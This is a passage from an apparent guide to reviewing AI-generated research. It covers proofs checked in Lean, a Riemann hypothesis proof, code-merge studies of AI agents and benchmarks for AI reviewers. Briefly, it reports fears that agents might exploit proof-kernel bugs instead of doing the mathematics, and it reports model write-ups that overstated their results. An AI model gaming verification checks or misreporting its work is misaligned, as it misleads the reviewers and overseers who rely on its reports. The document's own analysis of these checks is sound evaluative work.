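Deciding what was new takes similar care. Heise's *Creative solution* credits GPT-5.4 Pro with an approach through *Markov chains*, random processes in which each step depends only on the current position. The shares of water can be read as the probabilities of such a process. But in Castelvecchi (2026), *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Tao says that the solution established the link between numbers and probability only implicitly. On his blog, he writes that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the switch to von Mangoldt weights, though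 "not quite in the notation and framework presented here".

The theorem and the weights came from the submission. The experts shortened the proof, made the link to Markov chains explicit and extended the method to other problems, often with more help from AI. One result was a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. Alexeev and colleagues state that the human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI versions as starting points where appropriate.

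A reviewer can also describe the new idea too narrowly. Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times, and eight runs ended in a claim of success. According to Tao's quick reading, almost all of the ten used a random chain of divisors that hits each number with a suitable probability, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt process. The von Mangoldt weights may therefore be one version of a broader idea, and a reviewer who recorded only the weights would have understated the result.

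### A joke paper with a real objection

Most sloppy submissions are more mixed than Price's. In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, collapses on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus did so much of the work that Lawsen thought it deserved first authorship, but arXiv's rules don't allow that.

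The reply's core claim is that Apple's findings mainly reflect the design of the experiments and not a failure of reasoning. It depends on three objections:

| Objection | How to check it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution | Work out whether a solution exists | Correct |
| Tower of Hanoi answers could exceed the models' output limit | Compare the answer's length with the limit at each puzzle size | Depends on the size |
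| Automatic scoring couldn't tell a reasoning failure from a practical limit | Read the failed answers | A fair criticism, but it doesn't establish how many failures were of each kind |

The River Crossing objection is the strongest. In that puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, no sequence of crossings obeys the rules, so it is unfair to mark a model down for failing to find one. According to the reply's contribution statement, Lawsen noticed this mistake himself.

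The Tower of Hanoi objection needs some arithmetic. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Suppose that each move takes ten *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write, and that a model can write at most 64,000 tokens. A full answer then fits for 12 disks, at about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, at about 82,000. With these numbers, the length of the answer can't explain a failure at 10 disks. The real threshold could be lower, because a model may use much of its allowance on reasoning before it answers.

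The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described the paper as a joke filled with errors, not a genuine rebuttal. He was surprised that people took it seriously. In *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes him as saying he learned why when a researcher told him that they regularly have to review conference submissions of about this quality.

Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, points to multiple mathematical errors in the reply and rejects the idea that it refuted Apple. That seems right, because the reply's core claim includes the word "primarily", and its three objections don't establish that much. But Kellogg is also right that the reply contained legitimate criticism. The River Crossing objection depends only on the rules of the puzzle, so it would still hold without the rest of the reply, whether or not Lawsen was joking.

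The same test then applies to Apple's paper. Removing the impossible puzzles still leaves its results for the solvable ones and for the other kinds of puzzle. Both the readers who treated the reply as a refutation and those who dismissed it as a joke skipped this step.

### Crediting the submission with the reviewer's repairs

Experts fill gaps in an argument so easily that they may not notice doing it. Lichtman had worked on problem 1196, which presumably helped him understand the idea in the output. But the same knowledge could lead an expert to read a correct proof into a text that only hints at one. This *over-charitable reading* can cause the expert to accept a wrong submission.

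Using the marks from the fifth step, the reviewer can judge the submission both as it arrived and with the repairs. If the claim holds only in the repaired version, the submission didn't establish it, although the repaired version may still be well worth having.

Small repairs shouldn't count for much. Anyone in the field would correct a misprinted exponent the same way, and authors often leave out a standard lemma on purpose. For a larger gap, the reviewer can show the passage to a colleague without mentioning the repair. If the colleague fills the gap the same way from the text alone, the text probably contained enough information. If the colleague finds a different argument or can't fill the gap, the repair is more likely the reviewer's own contribution.

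Later checks also have to cover the version being judged. Castelvecchi writes that Barreto had ChatGPT's solution to problem 1196 certified in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but Alexeev and colleagues describe the certified proof as a version of their own proof. The theorem is true either way, but checking a rewritten proof wouldn't show whether the original had a gap.

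### Reading depth into vague text

When a sentence is vague, a generous reader may supply a meaning for it. Suppose a submission contains the sentence "Our approach captures how accuracy depends on scale." One reader may take this to mean that larger models did better in the experiments. Another may think the authors found a formula that predicts any model's accuracy from its size. The second claim is much more interesting, but the paper may contain nothing to support it.

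Two independent restatements can expose the problem. Two people read the submission separately, and each writes down the core claim and the list of dependencies, with a line reference for every item. They then compare both versions with the original, looking at:

- the conditions under which the claim holds;
- whether it covers all cases, most of them or only the ones tested;
- how strong it is, for example whether one thing causes another or merely accompanies it;
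- what result would prove it wrong.

If the two restatements differ, the reviewer should ask the author which one they meant, or else judge the weaker claim that the text supports. Matching restatements can both be wrong, because two specialists with the same training may have made the same generous guess. If neither reader can cite lines that support an item, they supplied it themselves. Two language models are a poor substitute for two people, since AI reviewers agree with one another far more than human reviewers do.

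Finding the claim this way takes too long for some submissions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read". Before reading such a paper, a reviewer can reasonably ask the submitter for the claim in one sentence and a list of the steps, with page numbers. The submitter will probably have a model write them, which is fine as long as the reviewer checks them against the paper.

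### When a model tidies the text

A reviewer might want a language model to rewrite a muddled paper before assessing it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewriting changes 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

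The team compared the versions using *embeddings*, which represent each text as a point so that texts with similar content lie close together. The models' revisions moved the essays farther than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

A language model can reverse a claim while correcting its grammar, which is especially worrying for a reviewer. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason, but Haiku still concluded that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". The same kind of swap in a proof would reverse an inequality.

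The study doesn't show how often a model would damage a technical paper. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so part of the shift may be harmless. The expert feedback also asked for changes in content, which may have led the models to change more than grammar. The researchers chose the example because it was striking.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, found that text rewritten by language models has fewer causal connectives and is more abstract, whether the prompt asks the model to "improve" the text or merely to "rewrite" it. Personal narratives differ from proofs, but reviewers use words like "because" and "hence" to see which step depends on which. A smoother text without them would be harder to turn into a dependency list.

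The evidence from academic claims is more reassuring. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told models to polish claims without changing their meaning. The people who checked the results agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. A single person comparing two versions could therefore easily miss a change, or object to one that doesn't matter.

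Asking the model for quotations is safer than asking it for a rewrite. For each item on the dependency list, the model copies the sentence that states it from the submission, and a text search checks that the sentence is there. The model can still pick the wrong sentence or miss the right one, but the search will catch any change in wording.

If the reviewer needs a rewritten version, either to follow the argument or to normalize the style, two people should compare it with the original sentence by sentence. They should check negations, comparisons, numbers, conditions and words such as "all" and "may" most carefully, because a small edit to any of these can change the claim.

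## Testing the core claim

A reviewer who has reduced a submission to one checkable sentence and a list of steps can start trying to break it. The order of the tests matters, because a single refutation ends the work. Suppose that one test takes c₁ hours and refutes the submission with probability q₁, while another takes c₂ hours and refutes it with probability q₂. Starting with the c₁ test takes on average

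c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂

hours, and the reverse order takes c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The c₁ test should go first whenever c₁/q₁ is smaller than c₂/q₂, that is, when it takes fewer hours per refutation.

Suppose a ten-minute test refutes 30% of submissions and an eight-hour test refutes 80%. Running the short test first takes 5.8 hours on average, and running the long one first takes 8.0. These averages assume that the tests catch unrelated errors. If the long test caught everything the short one could, running the short one afterward would be pointless.

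### Proofs

| Check | What goes in | What a pass proves | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and extreme cases | The theorem and a short program | The theorem holds in those cases | Every other case | Minutes |
| The hardest step | The step that earlier attempts lacked, and an expert | The new idea works | Slips in the routine steps | Hours to weeks |
| Formal checking | The theorem and proof in a language such as Lean | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the prose, and whether it is new or interesting | Often minutes to recheck, but hours to months to write |

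Checking small cases can refute a theorem, but it proves little if they all pass. Euler's formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 but not for n = 40, where it equals 41². Some theorems can't fail such a test. The bound in Erdős problem 1196, for example, contains an unspecified constant, and a large enough constant makes the bound true for any single set of numbers. A reviewer can still test the individual steps of the proof, for example by having a program confirm that the shares of water leaving each number add up to 1.

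The next thing to read is the part of the proof that does something nobody could do before. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to a proof discussed below, the proof has one hard estimate about prime numbers, and well-understood methods derive the final theorem from it. A separate check in Lean confirmed that the theorem follows if the estimate holds. An expert with one free day should therefore spend it on the estimate.

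Checking only the hardest step can miss an ordinary slip. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Language models can help find such errors. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) mentions a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo in which readers using AI reported problems within hours. Someone still has to confirm that a reported problem is real, but that takes far less time than reading 940 pages.

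In formal checking, the author writes the proof in Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* tests each inference against the rules of logic. This used to be a specialist's job, but Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it for their own papers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask the author of an unreadable proof for a Lean version.

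### What the formal statement says

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can largely answer the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

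People would notice that mistake, because the false statement can't be proved. Mistakes that make a theorem weaker are more dangerous. Suppose a theorem is about all numbers with some property, but an error in the definition means no number has it. The theorem is then true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of one or two lines.

The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in itself. A reviewer who checked only that the code compiled would wrongly conclude that Lean had verified the proof of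 the conjecture.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry are on a certain list. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof that compiles shows that the definitions didn't leave a group off the list, since that would make the theorem false, but it would still compile if they had added an object that doesn't belong there, because the theorem would only be weaker.

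### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. There was no paper, and according to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

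The submission was very badly presented by the usual standards, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. The statement was easy to check because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a version that experts had vetted. Volunteers put that version into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several proof checkers also accepted an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with the check.

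Alpöge had also proved a more general result for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and the statements of that result were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and checks what would go wrong without each one. In two of them, changing a strict inequality to a non-strict one would let in genuine zeros that make the statement false. Anyone can test a formal statement this way, by deleting a condition and looking for a counterexample to see whether the condition was there for the right reason.

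That left the possibility of a bug in the kernel. This was a reasonable worry, because Lean's developers had fixed bugs in August that could have let false proofs through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Lean uses several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that some people feared AI agents would exploit kernel bugs instead of doing the mathematics, but he hasn't yet seen an agent try this unless asked to.

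Rechecking the proof was quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche went through the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80. The con-leche check needs about 50 GB of memory. A fuller check that also runs Lean's own kernels needs about 100 GB and takes much longer, because those kernels use only one thread. Two older checkers stopped without a result because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A hurried reviewer might have recorded that as a failure, so it helps to check why a tool stopped.

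On November 25 a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran it through six kernels, and all accepted it after five hours. So nearly all of the original's length was unnecessary, and the excess had no effect on whether the theorem was true.

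Understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function. As of November 22, the guide reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proved none of them outright. The checks established that the theorem is true, which is all a reviewer needs to accept it. Mathematicians who want to use the new ideas elsewhere will also need the proof explained.

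### Bugs and code

A bug report should include the affected version, the result the reporter expected, and a *reproducer*, which is an input or small program that makes the fault appear. A maintainer can often run the reproducer in minutes, and should do so on a clean copy of the program, in a sandbox that keeps it away from other files. If the fault appears, the report is right about the behavior, but that behavior may be harmless or intentional. Output pasted into the report isn't enough because it can be faked, as Stenberg learned from the debugger session in the HTTP/3 report. When a report has no reproducer, asking for one takes less time than reading the analysis.

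To check a bug fix, the maintainer runs the reproducer with and without the change. The fault should appear only without it. This shows that the change handles that one input. To learn more, the maintainer needs tests written by someone else, because the author's misreading of the task will probably carry over into the author's own tests. If a model rounds prices to the nearest cent when the instructions say to round up, its tests are likely to expect the wrong prices too.

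Independent tests can pass a faulty change because they cover too little, or reject a correct one because they require an exact error message that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI notes that tests in open-source projects can be too strict because programmers write them to confirm one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. A failed test is therefore a reason to check what the test requires.

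In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measured how far a passing test result can be trusted. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points), it passed the tests written by the original human programmers, which it couldn't see. METR's staff then read 15 of the resulting code changes and judged that none could be merged as they were.

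| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Only the first row is about whether the code does its job. Most of the others are about polish, although brittle code can cause faults later. The sample is tiny, but passing the tests seems to be strong evidence that the code works and almost no evidence that it is polished. METR estimated that the changes that passed would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, whereas a person had typically taken 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. A reviewer who rejected these changes for missing documentation would have discarded working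 code to avoid, on average, less than half an hour of work on each.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so a refusal to merge doesn't prove that a change is faulty.

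To allow for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 68%. A model with a 34% merge rate, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the automatic tests. Maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some had poor code quality, some solved the problem but broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests. The last two are functional defects, and they show that the tests were incomplete. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had more changes whose only fault was code quality and fewer that failed the tests, so its work had improved more than its merge rate suggested. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond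 to a review.

Code can also need fixing after it is merged. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix (an invented figure), about 15% of the agents' changes would. Code quality may not explain the whole difference, because people may give agents different kinds of tasks.

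The models in METR's studies are now old. For newer models, the best evidence on whether maintainers would merge their code comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers wrote the grading criteria for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, requirements a solution must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria. This is a good model for any reviewer, because polish can't make up for a broken function.

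Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the blockers test thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug also finds the same bug in neighboring code. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Since a solution that fails a blocker counts as zero and none can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker. A maintainer who rejected all of that model's work as unmergeable would be wrong at least that often on these tasks. Merging whatever passes a few tests would still let in a lot of faults.

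Cognition also found that accepted human code isn't a perfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. During one audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a merged solution.

### Experiments

No program can check an experimental result the way the Lean kernel checks a proof, so the reviewer has to rule out the ways the result could be wrong, starting with those that need no new experiment.

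| Check | What goes in | What a pass proves | What it leaves open | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results | Raw outputs and scoring code | The reported numbers follow from the data | Whether the comparison was fair | Under an hour |
| Inspect baselines and leakage | Settings, training data and test data | The comparison was fair in those respects | What caused the gain | Hours |
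| Remove the claimed ingredient | Working code and computing time | The ingredient matters on this test | Whether it matters elsewhere | About as much as the original run |
| Try a fresh dataset | Data that the authors never used | The gain carries over to that dataset | Other settings | A new run, plus finding the data |

In the earlier example, a paper's method M solves 78% of test T, against 71% for the best previous method. The reviewer first asks for M's answers to all the questions and rescores them. A paper with invented or placeholder results will usually fail here, because there are no answers to send. Someone could fabricate the answers too, so for an important claim the reviewer should rerun a small part of the experiment.

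The *baseline* is the earlier method that M is compared with. If M had a week of tuning and the baseline ran with its default settings, the seven-point gain may come from the tuning. The reviewer can compare the baseline's score with the one in its original paper, and check that both methods had the same data and computing time.

*Leakage* means information about the test answers got into the training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions were also in M's training data, and M solves 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall score is 67%. A baseline without leakage that solves 62% of all the questions looks five points worse, though it may well be better on questions that neither method has seen. Searching the training data for the test questions catches exact copies but can miss paraphrases.

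If the comparison was fair, the next question is whether the gain comes from the idea in the paper. Researchers test this with an *ablation*, in which they remove the new component, keep everything else the same and run the experiment again. If M's score only drops from 78% to 77.5%, the component accounts for half a point, and something else produced the rest of the gain. M might still be useful, but the paper's explanation of why it works would be wrong.

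A fresh dataset guards against lucky selection. Say that an automated system tries 20 variants of a method, all with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test of 500 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 2.05 percentage points.

If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 1.87 standard errors above the truth on average, or 73.8%. A paper that reports only that variant appears to have found an improvement of nearly four points, but the variant should score about 70% on new data. In practice, the effect is smaller because variants tested on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes. It grows with the number of variants, though, and some systems can run hundreds overnight.

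Faults like these are hard to see in a finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research from the first idea to the written paper, looking for four faults: unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. Controlled experiments revealed several of these, some more severe than others. The study found the faults much easier to detect from the system's logs and code than from the paper alone, and it recommends that journals and conferences require both. Providing the logs takes little extra work, since an automated system produces them anyway. In the example above, they would show the 19 variants that the paper left out.

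Some submissions contain only a proposal, so there is nothing to rerun. The normalized comparison by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, covered only proposals. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

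The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall. The AI ideas lost the lead they had held as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Random assignment makes it unlikely that this happened because weaker researchers got the AI ideas. However, the study is small, its AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and the final scores are still reviewers' opinions. It still gives reviewers good reason to distrust how promising a proposal sounds, and to ask for a small pilot experiment before anyone spends 100 hours on the full project.

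### Novelty

A claim can pass all these checks and still not be new. Lean can't detect this, because a proof compiles whether or not its theorem is already known. The hobbyists' Christmas 2025 proof was a simple case, since Erdős had anticipated it in 1977 and the same question already had a published answer. Other precedents are harder to find because nobody had stated the result in the same form.

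Erdős problem 281, for example, starts with an endless list of whole numbers, such as 2, 4, 7 and so on. For each number, one picks a remainder and crosses out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. The problem assumes that the integers left over make up 0% of the total, whatever remainders one picks. It asks whether, for any target such as 1%, there is a fixed number of steps that gets the leftover share below the target for every choice of remainders.

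In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof that the answer is yes. People then noticed that the result follows quickly from two old theorems. Rogers proved that for a finite list, picking remainder 0 every time leaves the most integers. With 2 and 4, for example, crossing out the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4 leaves half of all integers, while crossing out the odd numbers and the multiples of 4 leaves only a quarter. A theorem that Davenport and Erdős himself published in 1936 implies that when all the remainders are 0, the share left after k steps falls toward its final value, here zero, as k grows. So if the share is below 1% after k steps with remainder 0, it is also below 1% after k steps with any other remainders.

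The AI proof was correct and took a different route, so it may still have some value. But the answer had been within reach for decades, and a search for the wording of the problem wouldn't have found it. A better search also covers stronger theorems that would imply the claim, and the same idea in another field's vocabulary. Language models can help by suggesting candidates that a specialist wouldn't know, which the reviewer can then check in the original sources. Finding nothing makes novelty more likely but doesn't prove it, so "we found no earlier proof" is safer than "first". For bug reports the search is usually much shorter, since most projects keep a public list of reported bugs.

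## Scoring automated research with rubrics, panels and AI reviewers

Testing a single claim can take from minutes to weeks. A laboratory whose agents produce dozens of reports overnight can't test every claim, and neither can a conference with 20,000 submissions. They need a procedure that gives comparable scores, and some evidence that those scores reflect technical merit. Researchers have tried auditing statements one by one, grading against a rubric, asking experts for a verdict and comparing submissions in pairs. The judges can be people or language models.

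### Auditing statements one by one

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, which is too much for anyone to retrace. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) therefore took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them into those that came from data analysis, those that came from the scientific literature, and interpretations that combined the two.

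Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They didn't see the code or papers behind it, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Checked | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
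| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Withholding the code was a good idea, because an expert who reads it may repeat its mistakes. But without it, two competent analysts can make different choices and get different results, so some of the refuted statements may have been defensible.

The core claim of a report is usually an interpretation, so the 57.9% matters more to a reviewer than the overall 79.4%. It is also the least certain figure, because it is based on only 19 statements and the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. The company that makes Kosmos chose the three reports, which it calls representative, so a random sample of Kosmos reports might score lower.

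One Kosmos report had the right numbers but claimed too much, which recalculating the numbers would not have revealed. Kosmos analyzed the brain chemistry of mice whose brains researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. Its figures for the 15 most affected chemicals matched the human team's almost exactly. It then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the production of new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule this out, because they contain only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

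Small error rates also compound. If a conclusion depends on three data analyses, each with an independent 85.5% chance of being right, all three will be right only about 62% of the time. The average accuracy of a report's statements is therefore not the probability that its main conclusion is true.

An auditor needs more than the finished text to find hidden faults in automated research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that, for the faults Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied, audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when auditors also had the system's working files.

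*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a Google research system that builds a chain of evidence as it works, and an automated protocol for checking the integrity of AI-generated papers. This could make it practical to audit every statement instead of a hundred. But linking a statement to its source doesn't test an inference that goes beyond the source, and in the Kosmos audit, the interpretations were the weakest part.

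### Splitting a result into gradable items

A *rubric* divides a result into small requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. The rubrics, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 gradable items in total.

PaperBench arranges its grading items in a tree whose branches carry different weights. The smallest items cover whether the code for a step exists, whether it ran, and whether its results match the paper. A language model graded them. Its F1 score against human graders was 0.83 out of 1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly awarded items. The best agent at the time scored about 21%.

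A total score can hide the most important difference between two agents' work. For example, a hypothetical rubric might give 50 points for writing code, 20 for running it and 30 for matching results. An agent that writes perfect code but never runs it scores 50, even though it has no evidence for any claim in the paper. An agent that completes half of everything, including half of the results, also scores 50.

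FrontierCode avoids this in software by giving zero to any solution that fails a blocker. A research reviewer can do the same with the dependency list for the core claim. Any item the claim would fail without becomes compulsory, and only the other items earn points.

ReplicatorBench, a 2026 successor for the social and behavioral sciences, also tests whether an agent can recognize when a study fails to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* explains that the benchmark grades three stages separately: finding the right information, designing and running the analysis, and interpreting the results against the original claim. The original studies include some that replicate and some that don't, so an agent can't do well by always reporting success. The rubric also covers how closely the agent followed its preregistered plan, the analysis it committed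 to in advance, which makes it harder to pick an analysis afterward for its results.

A judge can score a replication by comparing its result with the original study's. New research has no known result to compare with, so a judge using a rubric can check only whether the evidence supports the claim. The judge should write the rubric's requirements before seeing the results, because requirements written afterward may leave out whatever the agent failed to do.

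### Verdicts from experts who know the answer

Researchers who have answered a question but not yet published the answer are unusually good judges of an agent's attempt at it, because they know where such a study can go wrong. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. The main weakness of this method is that the judges may prefer their own way of doing the study.

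Two rejections are also very little evidence about agents in general. If agents succeeded at 77% of such questions, they would still fail two out of two about 5% of the time. The reasons for a rejection can be more useful than the count, because another expert can check them.

Epoch AI (2026) used a firmer standard in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and measured the improvement. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so an expert who read only the write-ups would have started from an inflated account.

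Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Any test with a hidden answer has this weakness, because once the answer is published, later models learn it and the experts have to find a new question.

### Choosing between two proposals

Judges often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used such comparisons to test whether models share experienced researchers' judgment about AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers judged them, four to each question. Each researcher scored the proposals alone on a scale from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner, and then revised the scores.

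The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. To estimate human agreement, the team compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The preferences and scores agreed 77% of the time.

These were the easy cases. Before discussion, and with all levels of confidence included, Baig and colleagues found only 53% agreement, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they counted only judgments made with strong confidence, and it rose further when they also required a clear gap in scores. Some disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and discussion can fix those. Others were about whether a technique would work, which only an experiment can settle. The study in which researchers carried out AI-written and human ideas suggests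 that experts may also misjudge which proposals would succeed.

The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is about the score expected from the best of 19 independent judges flipping coins over 92 pairs. The better evidence for Fable 5 is that it improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so there is no clear sign that newer models judge proposals better.

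The models also had biases that a venue can reduce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so a judge should see every pair in both orders. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs that shared one, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the models judged only about three more pairs correctly.

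Pairs are more informative when the right answer doesn't depend on taste. *Tampered ML* (2026) copies an experiment from a published paper and adds a subtle flaw, such as leaked test data. A human validator picks the better design, then sees the planted flaw and decides whether it was fair. This last step is necessary because the change may be a defensible choice or even an improvement, or the original may have had the same flaw.

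### Two studies of AI reviewers that seem to disagree

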